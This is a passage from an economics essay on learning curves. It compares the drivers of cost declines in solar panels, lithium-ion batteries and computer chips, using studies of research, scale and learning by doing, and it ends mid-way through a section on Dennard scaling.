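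Wartime factories also made long runs of nearly fixed designs, and Clancy thinks the evidence for the effect of experience applies best to this kind of production. Wartime contracts work in the opposite direction. Most aircraft contracts covered the manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee, so firms had less reason to save money than in a competitive market.

The wartime data do include some established products, but the war added little to their accumulated output. In their *Online Appendix* (2021), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimate that prewar output was about 1% of wartime output for tanks, about 21% for aircraft and about 200% for trucks. By these estimates, accumulated output doubled almost seven times for tanks and two and a half times for aircraft, but rose by only half for trucks. At a learning rate of 7%, experience would have made a truck about 4% cheaper, and wartime shifts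 in wages and material prices could easily hide a change that small.

The Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing, was the only one whose contract prices rose. Clothing makers may have had little left to learn, or they may have improved while inflation, which was 10% in 1942 and averaged about 6% a year for the rest of the war, raised their prices. A convincing test needs an old product whose accumulated output doubles many times, as has happened with solar panels since 2003.

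## Solar panels: what a flood of factory investment did to prices

Solar panels provide such a test. They were already an old product in 2003, with a long price record. On ITRPV's chart of price against total shipments, the points through 2003 lie close to a straight line. *Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics* (Pillai, 2015) cites three studies that put the learning rate before the boom at 18% to about 20%. Total shipments have doubled ten times since 2003. If the easy gains had run out, those doublings should have brought smaller price cuts than earlier doublings did.

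### Four years without progress

Germany's 2004 subsidy guaranteed a price for solar electricity, and world installations grew by 90% in a single year. Panel makers needed polysilicon, the purified silicon that chip makers also use, but its suppliers were slow to build new plants. According to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025), the suppliers had invested heavily before a slump in the chip industry in 1998, and they now wanted customers to pay in advance. Panel makers saw little reason to do so, because silicon accounted for only 39 cents of the $3.10 per watt that a panel sold for in 2003. Once the panel makers agreed, the suppliers needed 18 to 24 months to expand.

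The spot price of silicon, which buyers without a long-term contract pay, reached $475 a kilogram in March 2008. At that price, the 7 grams of silicon in a typical watt of panel would have cost $3.33. The manufacturers in Pillai's data spent an average of $3.50 a watt on the whole panel in 2008, so they can't have bought much silicon at the peak price. MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008) reports that panel makers paid mostly contract prices, and that silicon accounted for up to a third of a panel's cost.

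The same manufacturers had spent $3.30 a watt in 2005. Their costs did not fall over those years, although yearly installations more than quadrupled. But the high price of silicon pushed manufacturers to use less of it. They sliced it into thinner wafers, the discs or squares they make into cells, and cut their use from 13 grams per watt in 2004 to 10 in 2005 and about 5 in 2012.

### The Chinese factory boom

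The shortage also attracted new suppliers. *Déjà vu on the polysilicon market* (Bernreuter, 2024) describes polysilicon plants going up all over China. Their output arrived as the financial crisis and a cap on Spain's subsidies reduced demand, and the spot price fell to about $55 in little more than a year. By the end of 2012 it was below $16. The average cost of making a panel also fell, to $2.10 a watt in 2009 and $0.90 in 2012.

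Panel manufacturing moved to China at the same time. Chinese companies made 32% of the panels in Pillai's data in 2005 and 82% in 2012. Their costs were about 22% lower than those of other companies, even for panels with the same efficiency and silicon use. Pillai cites research that attributes the gap to a dense local network of suppliers and to help from provincial governments, including cheap land, free factory space and subsidised electricity. The subsidies shifted part of the cost of making panels to Chinese taxpayers rather than reducing it.

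Taxpayers and electricity customers elsewhere paid for much of the demand. Pillai cites an estimate that Germany's support for solar systems installed from 2000 to 2010 cost more than 53 billion euros.

### Where the savings came from

To study what the investment changed inside the factories, which prices alone can't show, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) built an engineering model of the cost of a panel, or module, in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*. They estimate that a panel cost $29.07 a watt to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. Cost fell by about 9% a year until 2001 and about 11% a year afterwards. The acceleration looks modest partly because the later period includes the shortage.

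In simplified form, their model is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per panel × share of output without defects)

Plant costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance, and wear on buildings and machines. Kavlak and colleagues assume that these costs per panel fall by about 17% each time a plant's output doubles.

Many of these quantities changed at once and their effects multiply, so the saving from each depends on the others. To divide up the total, the researchers take the natural logarithm of each change and multiply it by an average of the costs it affects. Between 1980 and 2001, for example, the share of sunlight that panels converted to electricity rose from 8% to 13%. The logarithm of 13/8 is about 0.49. Efficiency affects every part of the cost, which averaged about $12.30 a watt on their measure, so the improvement saved about $6 a watt, or 24% of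 the total fall of $25.

| Cause | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon for a given wafer area | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer defects | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% |
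| Total fall per watt | $24.99 | $3.00 |

Plant size mattered so much after 2001 because the other big savings had already happened. Silicon and other materials had become cheap enough that plant costs made up 57% of the remaining cost, and efficiency was improving more slowly, from 13% to 15.2%. The typical plant grew from 13 megawatts of panels a year to 1,000. Its output in number of panels rose about 41-fold, which cuts plant costs per panel by 63% in the model. Companies would not have built plants that large without expecting to sell the panels, and subsidies had created the customers.

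Kavlak and colleagues then sort the causes into broader groups. They count efficiency, wafer size, silicon use and half of the savings on other materials as results of research. On that count, research produced about 61% of the fall before 2001 and 43% afterwards. The share from economies of scale, including bulk buying of materials, rose from about 19% to 47%. Learning by doing, defined narrowly as improvement through routine production, contributed only about 7% in each period. If half of the research was private and responded to the growing market, policies that created demand account for about 60% of the whole fall since 1980. If private research achieved nothing, they account for about a third.

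These shares depend on modelling choices. A 2006 study by Gregory Nemet credited larger plants with 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001, against the 8% in the table, largely because it treated all costs as depending on plant size. Some of the ideas behind the savings came from publicly funded research. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, reports that university and government research programmes produced 10 of 16 breakthroughs in cell efficiency. Almost all of the twenty most important improvements in solar power date from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, so the boom may have put publicly funded ideas from a generation earlier into mass production. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that up to 23% of the fall came from outside the solar industry, mainly from chip making.

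In Pillai's company data, by contrast, the apparent effects of scale on cost disappear after controlling for the price of silicon, the amount of silicon used, panel efficiency, the shift to China and the industry's total investment. Taken alone, each doubling of the industry's accumulated output goes with a 19% fall in cost, and each doubling of plant size with a 22% fall. Costs fell 21% a year between 2005 and 2012, of which cheaper silicon accounts for 7 percentage points, total investment for about 5, lower silicon use for 5 and efficiency for 2.

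The two studies disagree about silicon mainly because they cover different periods. Pillai's data start during the shortage, so the end of the shortage looks like a large saving. Kavlak and colleagues compare 2001 with 2012, and silicon was cheap in both years.

Pillai's study found that a company's own spending on equipment did not noticeably lower its costs, but spending by the industry as a whole did. Pillai suggests that this was because equipment makers had economies of scale. When manufacturers bought twice as much new capacity in a year, they spent only about 66% more on it, so each unit cost about 17% less. Investment made panels cheaper partly through suppliers, an effect that a study of panel factories alone would miss. However, with eight years of data on 15 companies, Pillai can only roughly separate the effects of causes that were changing at the same time.

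### Progress or selling at a loss?

Silicon went through a second shortage after 2020. The spot price rose from under $7 a kilogram in June 2020 to $39 in August 2022, and manufacturers responded with another building boom. According to PV Tech's *The PV Review, 2025* (2025), silicon then fell from $32.70 in February 2023 to $4.40 in May 2024. Chinese panel prices have also fallen, by more than 60% since 2023, according to *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026) from IEA-PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar programme.

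Much of that collapse had causes other than technical progress. Panels now sell for 9 cents a watt, so a 60% fall means the price had been at least 22 cents and dropped by 13 cents or more. A panel now uses roughly 2 grams of silicon per watt, so the end of the silicon shortage alone would have cut the price by nearly 6 cents a watt. Competition also wiped out profits. ITRPV estimates that at the end of 2025 factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of panels a year, about twice what they shipped that year.

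Panel prices have fallen below cost. Eight leading Chinese manufacturers had combined revenue of about 256.6 billion yuan and a net loss of about 27.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *透视光伏行业三季报*, a review of third-quarter results (殷, 2026). Their costs were therefore about 11% higher than their revenue, which would put the full cost of a $0.09 panel at about $0.10.

That estimate is rough. The companies sell other things besides panels, and half-empty factories raise the cost of each panel above what it would be at full output. Local subsidies may hide some costs. Some companies have done much worse than the average. The silicon maker Daqo had a gross margin of −65.8% in the first half of 2025, so it spent about $1.66 on production for every dollar of sales. According to 陆 (2026), in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*, the wafer maker TCL Zhonghuan said in its third-quarter 2026 results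 that prices were hovering around cash cost. Cash cost covers the day-to-day expense of production but not wear on the factory, so companies can sell at that price for a while but can't earn enough to replace their machines.

The losses matter much less over the longer run. The price fell from $3.10 in 2003 to $0.09 in 2025, or about 30% per doubling, and adjusting for inflation would make the fall steeper. Using a cost of $0.10 instead of the 2025 price gives 29%. Even if the true cost were $0.18, twice the selling price, the figure would be 25%, still above the 18% to 20% of the years before the boom. The gain per doubling therefore continued through ten doublings under heavy investment and may have grown.

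ITRPV's learning rate for 1976 to 2025 is 26%, up from 24.9% two editions earlier. Some of that rise probably reflects the glut, since very low recent prices steepen the fitted line. The starting year makes a much bigger difference. ITRPV gets 40.8% when it counts only from 2006, but that period starts in a shortage and ends in a glut.

Costs also fell further than engineers might have expected. In 2018 Kavlak and colleagues calculated that cost would fall to 44% of its 2012 level, or about $0.48 a watt, if plants became ten times larger than in 2012, defects disappeared and every other item in their model improved by 25%. They meant this as an illustration, not a forecast, but panels now cost about a fifth of that $0.48.

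### The next doubling

Shipments barely grew in 2025, from 703 to 706 gigawatts. At that rate, cumulative shipments will take about four and a half years to double again, whereas the last ten doublings took an average of 2.2 years each. With a learning rate of 26% and constant shipments, the price would fall by about 8% in the first year, under 5% in the fifth and about 3% in the tenth. Between 2003 and 2025, the price fell by about 15% a year.

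Investors have already paid for enough factories to prevent the slowdown, and sales are now the constraint. Running at full capacity, existing factories would double the total in about 2.2 years, the average pace since 2003. PV Tech's *China to add 180-240GW of new solar PV capacity in 2026* (2026) forecasts 500 to 667 gigawatts of new installations worldwide this year. At 500 gigawatts a year, the next doubling would take more than six years. China, the largest market, installed 54% less in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Solar already supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, and IEA-PVPS lists crowded grids and negative power prices among the obstacles to adding more.

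Even a very ambitious expansion would involve few more doublings of installed solar capacity. ITRPV uses a scenario in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050 with 63.4 terawatts of solar panels, about 22 times the amount in place at the end of 2025. That is four and a half doublings in 25 years. At a learning rate of 26%, the price would fall to about 2.3 cents a watt.

The silver in a panel costs more than that today. According to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), silver contacts cost about 2.5 cents per watt at June 2026 prices, over a quarter of the panel's selling price. Making more panels does not make silver cheaper and could raise its price, because solar already uses about a fifth of the world's supply. Silver seems to set a floor on the cost of a panel, though manufacturers can lower it by using less silver or replacing it with copper. *ITRPV 2026* projects that TOPCon cells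 will need 6.3 milligrams of silver per watt in ten years, down from about 10 now.

### How much efficiency is left

Efficiency has a firmer limit. Light with too little energy passes through silicon without freeing any electrons, and when light has more than enough, the excess becomes heat. Physicists calculate that a silicon cell with a single light-absorbing layer can convert at most about 29.4% of sunlight. Today's TOPCon panels convert 23.5%, and ITRPV's forecast for single-layer panels in ten years is 26.3%. A panel is always somewhat less efficient than its cells because of frames, gaps and electrical losses.

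Since 2010, efficiency gains alone have cut the price per watt by about 8% per doubling, a rate that ITRPV describes as quite stable. Raising efficiency from 23.5% to 29.4% would cut the price by only another 20%, which would take fewer than three doublings at that rate. After that, single-layer silicon could get cheaper only through cheaper materials and manufacturing.

Tandem cells have a higher efficiency limit than silicon alone because they add a second layer that captures high-energy light more efficiently and lets the rest through to the silicon. In theory, two layers can convert more than 40% of the energy in sunlight. ITRPV forecasts that mass production will start around 2027 and that efficiency will reach 27.4% in 2028, about a sixth higher than today's panels. The leading candidate for the second layer is a family of crystals called perovskites, which have not yet been shown to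 last for decades outdoors.

The glut may make it harder to introduce such designs. Hart (2020), in *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation*, argues that subsidised Chinese expansion lowered prices but held back promising alternatives. The history of thin-film panels, which need no crystalline silicon, gives this view some support. Their production more than doubled in 2007, during the silicon shortage, but they now have about 2% of the market. A new type of panel has to compete with one that sells for $0.09 a watt, and the companies best placed to develop it are losing money.

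Better designs can still be profitable, however. Of the eight manufacturers that 殷 reviewed, only Aiko made money in the third quarter of 2026. It sells panels with all their electrical contacts on the back, which leaves the front free to absorb light. Abroad, these panels sell for 10% to 50% more than ordinary TOPCon panels. Analysts at the investment bank CICC think most smaller manufacturers lack the money and technical means to upgrade their factories to make such panels.

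## Lithium-ion batteries: how much of the fall came from production

Lithium-ion batteries have become cheaper about as quickly as solar panels. Solar manufacturers mostly improved one material, silicon, and built enormous factories to process it, while battery makers also kept changing the materials they used. A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes, the cathode and the anode, through a liquid electrolyte, and chemists can choose from many substances for each part. A battery pack for a car or a power grid contains many cells along with housing and electronics.

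### The price record

Lithium-ion cells first went on sale in 1991. Their price per kilowatt-hour of capacity fell from $7,500 that year to $181 in 2018, or about 97% after inflation, according to Our World in Data's *The price of batteries has declined by 97%*. The figures come from Ziegler and Trancik's *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2020), which combines 25 price series. Taken separately, those series imply yearly falls of 4.8% to 23%, so claims about the pace of progress depend heavily on the choice of data.

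Governments began subsidising electric cars on a large scale around 2010. China paid buyers from 2010 to 2022, and consumer subsidies worldwide reached $43 billion in 2022, according to Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*. Dividing the record into periods gives these yearly rates:

| Period | Product | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | Cells | 20% |
| 2000 to about 2012 | Cells | 10% |
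| 2014–2018 | Cells | 16% |
| 2010–2025 | Packs | 16% |
| 2021–2026 | Packs | about 6% |

Cell prices fell fastest in the 1990s, when the market was growing from almost nothing. The rate of decline then halved. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) gives average prices of about $990 per kilowatt-hour in 2000 and $260 in the early 2010s. After that the pace recovered, and prices halved between 2014 and 2018.

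This looks like an imperfect match for a field that slowed and then sped up when new money arrived. Ziegler and Trancik's count of cells sold shows faster market growth in the most recent years, but their measure in megawatt-hours does not. The rate for packs starts from $1,474 in 2010, which McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* takes from the research firm BloombergNEF. Electric-car packs were then a new product made in small numbers, so they had easy gains of their own to make. Japanese government data show the same pattern for car cells, whose price dropped steeply between 2012 and 2015 and more gradually afterwards.

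The recent slowdown includes the only two yearly price rises since BloombergNEF's surveys began in 2010. Pack prices rose 7% in 2022, to $151 per kilowatt-hour, after lithium and other materials became scarce and expensive. In 2020, BloombergNEF had predicted a price of $101 by 2023, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*. Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives the actual 2023 price as $139.

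The second rise came in 2026, when the average pack went up 5% to $117. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes it to tariffs in North America, new taxes in China and strong demand for batteries that store electricity for power grids. Packs for grid storage rose 23% to $89, while packs for electric cars rose only 2% to $104. The rise in storage prices partly reversed a 45% fall in 2025, during a glut in which Chinese factories made more than twice as many storage cells as the world installed. Even after the rise, storage packs cost about a third less than in 2024.

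BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Lithium carbonate, the raw material, has dropped from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, according to *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026). Tian Qingjun, an executive at the energy company Envision, estimates that this drop alone could cut the cost of storage systems by more than 15%. The 2025 fall and the 2026 rise in prices mostly reflect taxes, stock levels and the price of lithium rather than changes in manufacturing skill.

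### What made cells cheaper up to 2015

To find out what lay behind the longer trend, Ziegler and colleagues took the approach that Kavlak and colleagues had used for solar panels. They compared one standard product at two dates, the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The product was a cylindrical cell slightly larger than an AA battery, in the version designed to hold as much energy as possible. They estimate that it cost about $810 per kilowatt-hour to make in the first period and $210 in the second. In simplified form, their model is

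cost per kilowatt-hour = (materials + can and fittings + plant costs) / (charge × voltage × share of cells that pass inspection)

Storing more charge in each cell matters a great deal because it spreads every other cost over more energy. The can and its fittings cost 56 cents per cell in the late 1990s and 47 cents in the early 2010s, only 16% less. But the energy each cell held rose from about 5.3 to 10.9 watt-hours, so the cost of these parts per kilowatt-hour fell from about $106 to $43.

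| Cause | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| More charge packed into each cell | 38% |
| A larger usable share of that charge | 9.5% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Cheaper other materials and parts | 21% |
| Lower non-material costs (labour, electricity, equipment) | 14% |
| Less waste in manufacturing | 2% |
| Larger area of metal foil | −2.5% |

The estimate for charge density is fairly reliable, since it stays between 34% and 43% when Ziegler and colleagues vary their uncertain inputs. The estimate for non-material costs could be from 1% to 26%, because companies rarely publish what it costs to run a plant.

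Ziegler and colleagues then attributed about 54% of the fall to research, 30% to economies of scale and 2% to learning by doing, and left 14% unassigned. More than 90% of the research share came from chemistry and materials science. Some of these assignments are guesses. Cathode materials, for example, became cheaper because chemists replaced some of the cobalt, suppliers grew and metal prices moved, so the researchers split that saving equally among research, scale and other causes. Research remained the largest contributor in nearly every alternative split they tried.

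Nearly all of this happened after the batteries were on sale. Ziegler told MIT News that some analysts had expected research to matter less by that stage, yet it was still the biggest source of savings over the following two decades. That counts against the idea that a technology goes through a research phase and then a purely manufacturing one. It is weaker evidence against the experience curve, since growing sales may have prompted some of the research, as at the chemicals maker that Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied. The research category is also broad and includes work on pilot production lines, while learning by doing is defined as narrowly as in the solar study.

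Ziegler and Trancik also found that cell prices fell by about 40% with each doubling of the total number of lithium-ion patents filed. If we treat this as a measure of the returns to research, r is about 0.74, compared with about 0.3 for accumulated output. But this curve, like any curve fitted to steady growth, can't show what caused the fall in prices.

Several of the savings up to 2015 cannot be repeated. Cells carry surplus anode capacity for safety, and manufacturers had already cut that surplus from about 40% to 7%. The usable share of the cathode's charge had risen from 84% to 95%. Graphite, the usual anode material, stored 0.361 ampere-hours per gram in the later cells, close to its theoretical maximum of about 0.372. By the first intuition about mature fields, this design had used up many of its easy gains. Prices still fell quickly for several more years, so other savings must have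 replaced these.

### Learning in the electric-car years

The raw learning rate for cells is about 19% when the market is measured in megawatt-hours and about 20% when it is measured in cells. Earlier studies reported rates from 14% to 30%. Ziegler and Trancik recalculated the rate for every period of seven or more years between 1991 and 2016 and found no clear decline in later periods.

These rates do not show how much of the gain came from production, because the effects of experience and time are hard to separate. Barwick and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of production on the cost of electric-car batteries between 2013 and 2020. Their data cover 13 countries with about 95% of the world's electric-car sales and record which company supplied the battery for each model. Suppliers keep their costs secret, so the researchers worked backwards from car prices. They estimated how strongly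 buyers respond to price, inferred the markups that the carmaker and the battery supplier could each charge, and treated what remained as cost.

Like Ilzetzki, they then used an instrument, this time based on subsidies. Battery companies received more orders if their customers sold cars in countries with generous subsidies. From 2016 to 2019, China also limited subsidies to cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers, which suddenly raised demand for some companies' batteries and not others'.

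Barwick and colleagues also controlled for industry-wide technological progress, economies of scale, input prices and the carmakers' own experience in assembling electric cars. With these controls, their revised paper found that each doubling of a supplier's accumulated output cut its costs by 9.2%, about half the raw rate. Their January 2025 draft gave 7.5%.

At 9.2%, experience still accounts for 42% of the total fall in battery costs over those years, and industry-wide technology for another 34%, according to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a research brief from SCCEI at Stanford University. The 42% is much higher than the 2% that Ziegler and colleagues assign to learning by doing, partly because the two studies define learning differently. Barwick and colleagues count any saving that follows from a supplier's accumulated output, which can include upgraded equipment and better sourcing of materials.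 They also study newer factories making a different product.

Such factories had a lot to learn. The battery plant that Tesla and Panasonic opened in Nevada in 2017 at first scrapped 80% to 90% of what it made, and took years to cut that to 15%. At a scrap rate of 85%, a factory has to make almost seven cells for every one it can sell.

Learning also made subsidies more effective. In Barwick and colleagues' model, subsidies without learning would have raised electric-car sales between 2013 and 2020 by about 28%, and learning without subsidies would have raised them by 95%. Together they raised sales by 204%, because subsidised sales lowered battery costs, which led to more car sales. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how buyers and companies behave, which the researchers could only partly check against industry cost reports.

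### What the gap means for a forecast

Like the choice between Wright's law and a time trend, the choice between 19% and 9.2% affects a forecast mainly when growth changes. Battery demand in the first seven months of 2026 passed one terawatt-hour, as much as in all of 2023, according to Bird, an editor at the market analyst Benchmark. That implies growth of about 20% a year. If accumulated output also grows by 20% a year, a 19% learning rate gives a yearly price fall of 5.4%. Suppose instead that the true learning rate is 9.2% and that the rest of the 5.4% comes from a time trend. The two forecasts agree at 20% growth and separate on either side of it:

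| Yearly growth of accumulated output | Price fall with a 19% learning rate | Price fall with a 9.2% learning rate and a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 9.7% | 7.4% |

The raw rate therefore overstates both how much a boom would speed up progress and how much a slump would slow it. On the split forecast, doubling the industry's growth raises yearly progress by about a third.

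However, the controlled rate may be too low for this purpose. It measures what a supplier gains from its own production relative to other suppliers in the same year. Gains shared by all suppliers, including better machines from shared equipment makers and ideas copied from competitors, count as industry-wide progress. Pillai found such shared gains in solar panels, where the industry's investment lowered costs but a company's own investment did not. If the electric-car boom also paid for some of the industry-wide progress in batteries, the full effect of the money lies somewhere between the two rates, and we can't estimate it more precisely from these data.

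### Cost and energy density

Energy density, the amount of energy a battery stores per litre, has improved much more slowly than cost. Cells held about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and over 700 by the late 2010s, a 3.4-fold gain, or fewer than two doublings. Over roughly the same period, the energy storage a dollar buys rose 41-fold, or more than five doublings.

Ziegler and colleagues attribute about 48% of the fall in cost up to the early 2010s to changes that also raised energy density. But designers sometimes had to choose between lower cost and higher density. A phone maker will pay extra for a smaller battery, and for most of the industry's history phones and laptops were the main market. Ziegler and Trancik therefore also calculated improvement as price divided by density, which takes into account how compact a cell is as well as its price. On this measure, the yearly improvement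 is 17% rather than 13%, and the learning rate is 27% rather than 20%.

They conclude from this difference that manufacturers who stop pursuing density might cut costs faster than the historical record suggests. A battery in a container next to a solar farm does not need to be small.

### Did new chemistries restart the curve?

The industry has since tested that idea with lithium iron phosphate, a cathode material without nickel or cobalt. It stores less energy per litre than the nickel-based materials that most American and European carmakers preferred, but it is cheaper and more stable when hot. Its share of the electric-car battery market rose from 6% in 2020 to 40% in 2023. In 2025, iron-phosphate packs cost $81 per kilowatt-hour and nickel-based packs $128, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025).

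At those prices, raising iron phosphate's share from 6% to 40% would lower the average price of a pack by about 13%, roughly what two-thirds of a doubling of cumulative production would bring at a 19% learning rate. This gain comes only once, because a buyer who has switched can't switch again. So far, then, iron phosphate has lowered the curve without clearly making it steeper.

The shift to iron-phosphate cells also changed which shortages matter. In 2022 expensive metals raised the price of nickel-based batteries, and with it the average battery price. In 2025 cobalt prices rose sharply after the Democratic Republic of the Congo limited exports, but battery prices still fell, partly because fewer batteries needed cobalt. In 2026 demand for storage outran the supply of the cheaper iron-phosphate cells in China.

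Sodium-ion cells replace lithium with sodium, which is far more abundant. They averaged $80 per kilowatt-hour in China in 2026, against $58 for iron-phosphate cells, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), so they have not yet lowered the price of storage. However, manufacturers have made few of them, so doubling the total made so far would take little money. At a 19% learning rate, the price would reach $58 after about one and a half doublings. Iron-phosphate cells may cost less than $58 by then, especially if lithium stays at its current price, which leaves little reason to avoid it.

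Sodium-ion makers are also competing on lifetime. In September 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Hithium launched a cell that it rates for 20,000 charging cycles, in a storage system with an expected life of 30 years (Colthorpe, 2026, *Hithium unveils 20,000-cycle sodium-ion cell and 4MWh BESS*). A longer-lasting battery can be the better purchase even at a higher price, but a learning curve drawn in dollars per kilowatt-hour of capacity would not show the longer life.

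Solid-state batteries, which use a solid electrolyte instead of a liquid one, are at an earlier stage. BloombergNEF expects them, along with silicon and lithium-metal anodes, to help drive the next round of price cuts. The new anodes could raise energy density past the limit set by graphite. Nobody can measure a learning rate for solid-state batteries until factories sell them in volume.

Battery makers have been able to change materials this often partly because cells are easy to modify. Ziegler and colleagues note that a new cathode material can usually go into an existing design without new machinery or new versions of the other parts. Judging by Clancy's account of production steps that depend on one another, this helps because an improvement to one part of a cell seldom spoils the rest. A battery that needs a new kind of factory would not have this advantage. Ziegler and colleagues worry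 that lithium-ion could become so cheap that such rivals never get the sales they need to improve, and suggest long-running public research funding as one protection.

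## Computer chips: steady progress bought with rising effort

Chip makers' research budgets grew year after year for more than four decades, without a sudden surge like those that followed the solar and electric-car subsidies. A chip with more transistors, which are tiny electronic switches, can do more work at once. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years throughout this period, so the pace stayed the same even as spending rose.

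### Counting the researchers

The best-known study of this is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They calculated

research productivity = yearly growth of the transistor count / effective number of researchers

For the numerator, they assumed that Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, with a doubling every two years. That equals continuous growth of 35% a year.

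To measure research effort, the bottom of the fraction, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they counted only the share spent on chips, which they estimated from the companies' patents. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of such graduates the money could have hired. If spending rises tenfold while salaries double, effort has risen fivefold. Dividing by salaries also accounts for any fall in researchers' talent, because a weaker recruit earns less and so adds less to the count.

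Effort on this measure rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by 6.8% a year. Transistor counts grew no faster at the end than at the start, so research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years.

### Offsetting a decline, or buying a bargain

Bloom and colleagues conclude that growing budgets only made up for ideas getting harder to find. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* is gloomier. It argues that the industry can't keep increasing its research effort as Moore's law requires, and that this explains much of the recent slowdown in computing power. "Eroom", which is Moore spelled backwards, refers to this ever larger effort.

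Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy on AI risk, thinks, based on the same numbers, that research effort was very productive. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that computing operations per second per dollar rose a million-fold over the period. An 18-fold rise in effort is 4.2 doublings and a million-fold gain is about 20, so computing per dollar doubled about 4.8 times for each doubling of effort. This ratio is r in the research equation. Using transistor counts instead gives an r of 35% divided by 6.8%, or 5.1. Shulman's own range is four to five.

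That is about fifteen times the r of an industry with a 20% learning rate. Bloom and colleagues estimate how quickly improvements in several fields get harder to find, and their figures imply an r of about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole and 0.1 to 0.4 for most crop yields. Past progress makes further progress harder to a lesser degree in chips than in any other field they studied. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because effort grew quickly and used up the available ideas sooner.

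Both readings can be right. If the industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, with growth slowing from 35% a year to about 9%. With the extra effort, they rose about three-million-fold, or roughly 3,000 times as much. On these estimates, the extra effort kept progress from slowing but didn't speed it up.

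The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* doubts that the growing effort is surprising. Chips had become about 32 million times denser, so the next doubling meant adding as much density as all previous doublings combined. Needing 25 times as many researchers (the figure quoted there) therefore seems modest to the commentator. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, remarking that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

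Shulman is interested in r because AI systems may one day do chip research themselves. Doubling computing would then roughly double the research workforce, which would be enough for several more doublings of computing. Shulman adds that progress would be slower if the work needed other inputs that did not grow as fast, and that the return has probably become "a bit lower" as Moore's law nears its end.

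### How to count the effort

The implied r depends heavily on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several versions:

| Research spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's spending, scaled by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold | 7.3 |
| The same, with conglomerates and memory-chip makers at half weight | 11-fold | 6.3 |
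| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| All spending by specialist chip firms, with conglomerates and memory-chip makers at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.6 |

Patents make a large difference because semiconductors fell from 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The Intel row is the least informative. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its budget grew mostly because it went from a start-up to a giant. Even the main estimate changed a good deal during the study. A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues had a 75-fold rise, which would imply an r of about 3.5, but their 2020 article kept the figure of 18.

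Nintil, a research blog, reanalyzed the data and found that Intel dominated the total. Intel's research budget grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its rival AMD grew 2.4-fold. Intel may therefore have been getting worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas getting harder to find. To check, the blog excluded companies that mainly design chips and counted only the equipment makers and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for others to sell.

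Their combined spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. That is an 8.1-fold rise in effort after adjusting for salaries, or 8.3-fold after adjusting for consumer prices. The blog estimates that transistor counts rose 404-fold over the same years, which gives an r of about 3. TSMC was young in 1995, so this may overstate the growth in effort for the same reason Intel's figures do. But the blog found no plausible way of analyzing the data that made research productivity constant.

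By contrast, American companies in general now get more patents per unit of research than they used to, according to a new 45-year dataset described in the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026). This is only weak evidence about chips, because each doubling of the transistor count could need more patents than the last.

Every row of the table has a more basic problem. Effort and transistor counts both grew steadily, so by Sahal's result r can't show how much of the progress came from effort rather than something else, such as advances in other sciences.

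### Density, speed and cost

Bloom and colleagues used the transistor count because it is the original and most famous version of Moore's law. Shulman's claim is about computing per dollar, which is closer to what buyers want. For about thirty years the choice of measure mattered little, because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper.

The link between size and speed came from a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues set out in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

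capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

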